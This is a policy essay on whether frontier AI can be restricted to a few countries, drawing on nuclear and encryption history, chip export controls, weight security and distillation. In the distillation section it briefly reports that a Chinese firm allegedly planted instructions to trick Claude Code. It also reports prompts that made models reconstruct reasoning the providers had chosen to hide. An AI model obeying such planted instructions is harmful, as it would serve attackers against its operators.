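Four countries have built nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, far fewer than President Kennedy feared, and one of them later gave its weapons up. The treaty was only partly responsible, because American security guarantees also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes.

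India showed that a country could get most of the way to a nuclear bomb with foreign help meant for civilian use. In May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

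If one nuclear exporter refused a sale on security grounds, a competitor could take the business. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and agreed on common export rules. This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. France took part from the start, although it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for almost two more decades. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group exempted India from its requirement to open all nuclear facilities to inspection.

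Many countries resent the arrangement. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that experts think the treaty survives but has lost legitimacy. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. But North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty, so this kind of bargain can apparently last a long time even when it is unpopular.

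### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has about 3×10²⁶ times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. At the start of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The government generally allowed only 40-bit keys in exported mass-market software, so Netscape offered a strong version of its web browser for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the weak version in eight days, using idle time on computers he had access to.

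By then foreigners could easily get something better. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program with strong encryption. People posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the program's source code on paper, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them back into a computer.

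American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who did not face US limits on encryption exports. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the government had already announced plans to relax the rules. From January 2000 companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a one-time review.

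Export controls on encryption probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products abroad, because large companies obeyed the law. But they did very little to stop anyone who wanted it. They also left a security weakness that outlasted them. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old, weaker keys made for export.

### What makes a restriction last

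The nuclear regime had several advantages that the encryption controls lacked. Bombs need a scarce physical material, and making it takes facilities that outsiders can find. Most non-members accepted a bargain, and the members had reasons to police one another. Controls on AI would have some of these advantages, but less securely.

Advanced chips are the part of AI that most resembles enriched uranium. Few companies can make them, and Belfield points out that they are hard to stockpile because each new generation soon makes the last uncompetitive. But a bomb needs a fairly fixed amount of uranium or plutonium, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so the same stock of chips becomes more dangerous every year.

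Model weights are more like PGP because they are so easy to copy, but two differences help the members. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while the largest models need expensive servers, so chip controls still limit what a thief can do with stolen weights. A frontier model also falls behind within months, whereas a good cipher from the 1990s still works today. Training methods are harder to contain than either chips or weights, since researchers remember them when they move to a new employer.

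Outsiders can see a large data centre about as easily as a nuclear plant. Belfield expects that a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, roughly the electricity demand of a city of a million people. It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, because a data centre that serves customers can look just like one that is training a forbidden model. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with enrichment plants, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but they can measure the uranium that goes in and comes out. Belfield suggests remote checks that would show whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing. A company that trains a model and keeps it for internal use also leaves no trace like that of a nuclear test, which is very hard to hide. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days.

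The nuclear bargain looks harder to copy for AI. A country could give up nuclear weapons in 1968 and still have nuclear electricity, and its neighbours would be giving up weapons too. Designs like Forethought's offer something similar by giving non-members access to models they may not build. But Zaidi and Dafoe argue that AI has much greater economic potential than nuclear technology had in its early years, so a non-member would be giving up more. They also argue that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, and that AI has no obvious point where further gains matter so little. The 70,000 warheads of the 1980s suggest that governments don't always stop building at that point. Still, a country that gave up frontier AI might fall further behind every year, while a country without the bomb in 1968 had some idea of how far behind it would be.

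Policing may be the weakest point of a similar arrangement for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear exports during the Cold War because neither wanted more nuclear powers, and the suppliers were mostly governments or companies that governments could control. AI development is led by private companies that compete for customers across borders. Publishing a model's weights makes it available to the whole world at once, which no reactor sale ever did, so one member that publishes can undo everyone else's restraint. An AI version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would therefore need to include China, or at least there would need to be some reason for Chinese companies to stop publishing strong models.

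An AI agreement would also have to work much faster. The NPT came 23 years after the first bomb, and Belfield notes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, only got its model agreement on inspections in the early 1970s. A country can leave the NPT with three months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for an AI agreement because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The other members would then have just enough time to respond before a rival outside the agreement caught up.

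## Can everyone else be kept from the chips?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. This is its longest-running restriction on frontier AI, and chips ought to be the easiest ingredient to control. Somebody has to make, ship and plug in every chip, so governments can count chips, unlike ideas or files. Belfield thinks a frontier training run in 2030 could take tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent, so a government could lose track of a few thousand chips without much harm.

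### A narrow supply chain

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it send one to China. Factories can make fairly advanced chips on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slower and costs more.

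An AI chip, or accelerator, has two main parts. The logic does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the logic, supplies data fast enough to keep it running. Nvidia designs accelerators but owns no chip factories, so it buys the memory from one set of companies and pays another company to make the logic.

| Step | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
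| EUV lithography machines | 1: ASML | None of its own, probably until after 2030 |
| Advanced DUV lithography machines | 2: ASML and Nikon | Relies on imports |
| Making the most advanced logic | 3: TSMC, Samsung and Intel | SMIC makes logic about half as dense as TSMC's |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT is expanding production, about two generations behind |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and others | At least 11 companies, led by Huawei |

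The first four steps fit Belfield's count of one to three suppliers each, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the nuclear goods. In practice, supply is even more concentrated, because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading accelerators. More companies design accelerators, but most of them depend on the same factories and the same three memory companies.

Few of these suppliers are American, so the United States needs either cooperation from their governments or legal leverage over the companies themselves. It has such leverage through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology.

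### American controls since 2022

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China that fell just inside the limits. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, and Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth before the US government began requiring licences for it in April 2025.

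In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed shut out. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule also governed where buyers could put the chips and how they had to secure them. No government has come closer to a worldwide system of members and non-members. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally did so in November 2026 without having enforced it.

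The administration also loosened the controls on China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more capable version of the H100, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now consider applications case by case for chips below two limits, one on memory bandwidth and one on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200's TPP is about 16,000, below the limit of 21,000. Exporters must also show that American customers have enough chips.

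In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But much of the resistance came from Beijing, which told some companies it would approve purchases only in special circumstances such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

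By November Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, although it still earned $2.4 billion in three months from selling less advanced chips in the region. So in December 2026 a Chinese company is allowed to buy an H200 under licence but probably can't get one from Nvidia. Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remain off limits.

Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, which was generally legal. A rule of 16 November restricted this. According to the Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that will give companies from China, or any of 21 other embargoed countries, more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 750 H100s. Even at full speed, 750 H100s would take around ten months to do the computation used to train GPT-4, so the limit leaves room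 for ordinary business but hardly any for frontier training. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, an odd gap that ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts the government will close.

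### The bills in Congress

All these rules come from the executive branch, which can change them at any time. Three bills would write parts of the policy into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December to put them in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

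The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and has provisions against remote access. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a committee voted 42 to 2 for an earlier House version, which would have given Congress 30 days to stop certain export licences.

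The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have some way of showing whether they had been diverted, such as location tracking or an inventory check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the House committee's version gives Commerce up to a year to impose this requirement and allows "periodic" inspections as one of the methods. A smuggler who knew when the inspectors were coming could return the chips for the inspection. Nvidia and others in the industry used to argue that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to install its own tracking software.

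As introduced in April, the MATCH Act would ban sales to China of the DUV machines that SMIC uses to make its most advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, after which the United States would impose them on foreign companies itself. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap. The bill originally banned such servicing outright, but the current version would allow it with American permission.

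### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all AI compute in the country. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of SpaceXAI's total compute at that date. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

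To reach the figure, Epoch AI first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. The largest case involves servers worth $2.5 billion from the American manufacturer Supermicro. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second adjustment, which is mostly guesswork, it assumed that the authorities and the press detect between 10% and 80% of the trade.

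The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal, and multiplies the number of dealers by how much each probably sells. It gave about 700,000, compared with about 530,000 from the missing-chip method. It is reassuring that the estimates are close, though the methods may share some errors. Customs records are also consistent with smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

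Smuggled chips aren't as useful as the total suggests, because many of the known sales involved only a few hundred chips at a time. A company that wants to train a frontier model needs tens of thousands in one place, which it can rent. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips make up only a fifth of China's compute, but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of 1 million H100-equivalents rented this year out of a Chinese total of 4.6 million. Before the November rule, the institute expected the rented amount to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

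The new rule could therefore matter more than any other measure since 2023. ChinaTalk thinks it could add about six months to the American lead if it is enforced, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain. But large data centres are easier to police than chips smuggled in suitcases, because they stay in one place and their owners want to keep buying from Nvidia.

China still has far less compute than the United States, even counting smuggled and domestically made chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The 10% includes chips made in China but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

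### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia's shipments there fell 44% to 678,000. These figures come from the research firm IDC, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). In units shipped alone, Huawei had nearly caught up with Nvidia in China.

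But Huawei's chips are much weaker. Its best one, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to sell 5.9 million worldwide, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would then produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Memory is the main bottleneck for now. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips. Half of the chips use slower memory, and most of the rest use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile will probably run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided it in 2028, its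 output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Memory should get easier to find by the end of the decade, but logic will then be the problem. Without EUV machines, SMIC can't make circuits as dense as TSMC's. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of logic, but its first AI chip built that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack logic with much finer circuits.

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China and expects it to become independent in AI chips in 2027 or 2028. It notes that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost fourteenfold between late 2023 and late 2025, but much of that growth came from a chip with logic made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI's forecast seems better founded because it tracks the parts Huawei needs to buy, though it would be badly wrong if China produced working EUV machines early.

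### What Chinese developers have built

The controls are meant to hold back Chinese models, but so far they haven't done so by much. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for China, and in early 2025 its R1 model came close to the best American ones in user rankings. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and soon published its weights. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models at cyber tasks.

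Even so, the average lag of seven months is surprisingly small given the difference in compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. Heffernan reports that, by the institute's reckoning, this should produce a lead of 13 months, but the actual lead is about six and a half. The institute attributes the shortfall to distillation from American models. If so, the chip controls work better than the small lag suggests, but distillation undoes a good part of their benefit.

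Chinese developers also haven't had to rely only on Chinese chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese companies trained six leading models on Blackwells. They could only have rented those chips or bought them from smugglers. Moonshot has been accused of using restricted chips in countries such as Thailand, though China's embassy calls the accusations entirely unfounded. So the strength of Chinese models may be evidence that developers got around the controls, but it is much weaker evidence that China could keep up if the controls were effective.

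DeepSeek's experience with Huawei suggests that it would struggle without Western chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company was still serving most of its users on Western hardware. Software is part of the problem. Nvidia's is mature, while Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and badly documented. Even so, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. In rated performance, those chips equal roughly 80,000 H100s, about a fifteenth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

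DeepSeek has said fairly openly that chip restrictions hold it back. In 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its technical report on the V3.2 model, published in late 2025, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than leading American ones because it had been trained with less compute. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is more optimistic, and told the People's Daily that there was "no need to worry" because Huawei could match its rivals by linking many chips together. But Ren has a commercial interest in saying so, since Huawei sells the alternative to Nvidia's chips, and TechCentral points out that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had meanwhile spent billions stockpiling Nvidia's.

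Money may still explain part of the gap. Heffernan cites projections that five big American technology companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for China's four largest. Chinese companies might have fewer chips even if they could buy any chip they wanted. But they might also be spending less because the best chips aren't for sale to them, and nobody can observe what they would have spent without the controls.

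### Have the controls helped Huawei?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complains that the controls forced his company to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. A Chinese company that can't count on Nvidia has a reason to put up with Huawei's software, and its complaints and payments help Huawei improve. On this view, the controls give the United States a few years of delay but a stronger competitor later.

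The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, in large part because controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips it can make. The institute also expects Beijing to create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does. Consistent with this, Chinese regulators banned companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again in July 2025, and they were similarly unenthusiastic about the H200. China had also set targets for making its own chips in 2015, long before the AI controls.

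Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different controls. The ban on selling China finished chips probably sends customers to Huawei, but the restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory keep Huawei from serving most of them. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that the United States should keep its controls because Huawei can't catch Nvidia, and on present forecasts that claim about Huawei looks right until about 2030. Selling China the machines while refusing it the chips would be a mistake, since it would give China both the motive and the means to replace Nvidia. This has been happening to some extent, as SMIC makes its best chips on imported DUV machines that foreign engineers still maintain.

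China is also the hardest country to keep out. It has its own chip designers, factories and memory makers, and the money to subsidise all of them for years. Saudi Arabia, Brazil and India would have no comparable domestic industry to rely on if foreign suppliers refused to sell. A regime could probably exclude those three countries fairly easily, provided the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all cooperated, but the United States currently prefers to sell to all three.

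## Can everyone else be kept from the models and the methods?

Even a perfect chip embargo would leave outsiders other ways to catch up. They could steal a member's model weights, learn its training methods, or hire the people who know them. They could also buy access to a member's model and train their own on its answers. And an outsider that already has a good model can publish it, which no member can prevent.

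### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model.

That study extends a 2024 report from RAND on weight theft. RAND's earlier team found 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They defined the five security levels by the attacker each should stop, and the newer study applies the same scale to training methods:

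| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it takes to protect methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good industry practice |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Programmes to catch insiders, separated networks, supplier checks |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by capable states | Isolated, shielded workplaces and government-style vetting |
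| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same, with knowledge divided up even more strictly |

The RAND finding that matters most for a restricted regime, as Hastings-Woodhouse reports it, is that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write down what level five requires, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The programme aims to give the government and industry the option of level five if they come to need it.

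One cheaper defence is to limit how fast data can leave the company, since model files are so large. A model with 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up about 2 terabytes at one byte each. Sending that out would take two days at 100 megabits a second, but six months at one megabit a second. The limit only works if the weights stay in one place. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept them on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer.

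Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had limited outgoing data, among many other controls. It said the controls were designed to stop criminal gangs and most other attackers, but not states that target it with sophisticated methods. That is roughly level three. Its defences may be better now, but it is delaying its next model partly to improve security, so it presumably isn't satisfied with them. OpenAI has also tightened its security, reportedly by keeping sensitive work on isolated computers and blocking outside connections by default.

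Model weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks came through people the developer trusted, without any espionage. A regime that gave trusted partners copies of its weights would run the same risk, but partners who could only send requests to the developer's servers would never hold the files.

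There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in November 2026 that it was "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was already stealing them from American companies. He thought the Chinese government might therefore have fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He offered no evidence, although RAND's finding makes the idea plausible. The behaviour of Chinese companies is weak evidence against such theft. American agencies accuse them of going to great lengths to disguise millions of requests to Claude and GPT, which they would have little reason to do if they had the weights. But a spy agency might have stolen weights and not shared them with the companies.

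### Learning the methods

Training methods are harder to guard because the same method may exist as code, in an internal document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include in this category model designs, ways of cleaning data, techniques for improving a model after pretraining, and tricks that make it run faster. Some of the most valuable methods also take very few words to explain. Participants in the team's 2025 workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

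The 20 experts in that study were more worried about people than about computers. They considered it highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill to spy through human contacts and exploit weaknesses in staffing and procedures. The study lists 44 ways for methods to leak. Its main remedy is to divide up knowledge so that few employees understand the whole system, but at levels four and five this would interfere with ordinary work. Researchers might face limits on whom they could talk to and where they could travel.

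A stolen method is worth more to some developers than to others, because using it takes chips, data and good engineers. Better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year, so a developer that obtained a year's worth of a rival's improvements would gain roughly as much as if it had tripled its chips. But if China has a sixteenth of the American compute for training, as the Institute for Progress estimates, it would still have only a sixteenth of the effective compute even if it knew every American method. However, a stolen method stays useful for several generations of models, whereas stolen weights are only one model.

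Outsiders can also work out a method for themselves, often just from knowing that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasoned at length before it answered. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, another reasoning model, and published an account of how it trained the model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal pattern, in which one company makes an advance and its rivals identify and reverse-engineer it. A developer that kept its models entirely in-house would give rivals fewer clues, though they could still discover the idea independently.

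Preventing outsiders from rediscovering frontier methods would be very difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with about half of them using less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the biggest advances show their full benefit only at scale. Outsiders with few chips can therefore find promising ideas, but they will struggle to tell which ones matter at the frontier.

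Scher lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying a ban on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, surprise searches and inspectors stationed at AI companies. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. But that estimate assumes a worldwide halt that every government enforces. If member countries could continue their research, other governments would have to prosecute their own scientists for work that was legal elsewhere, and it is hard to see why they would.

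### Staff who move

Researchers often change employers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company, and several had worked on GPT-3 there. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer generally can't enforce a contract that stops a worker from joining a competitor. Employers can sue over stolen documents or disclosed trade secrets, but researchers who leave still remember which experiments failed.

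Some researchers change jobs across the line a regime would draw between the trusted powers and everyone else. In December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. The move was legal, and nothing suggests that he took confidential material. But an experienced researcher with good judgment about what to try can save a new employer months of work. Such people are also scarce. Scher estimates that the number of researchers relevant to frontier development is in the thousands or tens of thousands.

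Other employees do take documents. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. While working with two Chinese technology companies, Ding had copied text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google spends heavily on security, but he got the material out without hacking.

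Members could lengthen notice periods, pay people to stay, or screen them as governments screen weapons scientists. They could also refuse to hire foreigners, but would lose much of their talent. Researchers who moved between permitted developers would be less of a problem, because they would spread methods only among members.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation requires only access to a stronger model, not theft of its files. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters reported the case in a November 2026 investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

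Distillation doesn't give a student model all of its teacher's abilities, and the developer still needs a lot of computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would depend on other people's breakthroughs.

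In April 2026 the White House accused foreign actors of doing this on an industrial scale, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* give the details:

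| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of requests since mid-2025, to 18 American models including Fable 5 |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Collecting reasoning data, and trying to trick Claude Code with planted instructions |
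| StepFun | Extracting reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Taking billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, the companies used fake accounts and sent requests through resellers that strip out customer information. When an American provider blocked one route, the system automatically switched to another. In some prompts, they asked the model to imagine and describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to get around the provider's decision to hide that reasoning. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

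China called the accusation "groundless", Lim and Kok report, and its embassy described it as an attack on the country's AI development. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's account of the charges. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. They made no firm commitments. Distillation is also legal and common outside China, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

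Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. The agencies called it the "core" of the six companies' strategy, and the American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the American outputs. In at least one case, the timing supports the more modest view. Fable 5 came out only weeks before Kimi K3, so it can hardly have shaped most of K3's training, though older Claude and GPT models may have contributed much more.

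Providers can try to detect distillers and share information about them. The agencies also suggested secretly giving suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never find out. None of this would do much against small projects. The Shanghai team needed only 5,000 answers from o1, and collecting that many looks like ordinary use.

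The reliable way to stop outsiders from training on a model's answers is to withhold the model. The developer would also have to withhold any smaller models distilled from it, since outsiders could learn from it indirectly through those. Using safeguards alone to separate a public model from a restricted one, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, does little to prevent such training because the underlying model is the same.

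But developers earn nothing from a model that nobody can use, and they rely on revenue to rent chips and pay for the next model. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its Claude Code programming tool in May 2025. Developers could compromise by selling only models that are a generation old, so that distillers would always learn from a model the developer had already surpassed. Customers might then go to a competitor with a newer model, unless all the members agreed to wait.

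### Models that outsiders publish

Some of those customers would switch to Chinese models. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which trail the American frontier by months, and American companies already use them widely. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use these models. The committees collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the firms had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

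The main attractions were price and flexibility. Uren (2026), citing the committees' report in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A company that has the weights can also adapt the model to its own data. Anysphere built a coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, sent 60% of its American traffic in August to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Its customers like to compare models, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, but it also excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own servers.

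The committees' chairmen compare this to Huawei's telephone equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The chairmen warn that AI models will be harder to trace, because anyone can download one, rename it and build it into another product. Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" about the security risks to the companies themselves. The report says ordinary tests might miss hidden problems, but they might do so in any AI system, and DoorDash already treats the model's outputs as untrusted.

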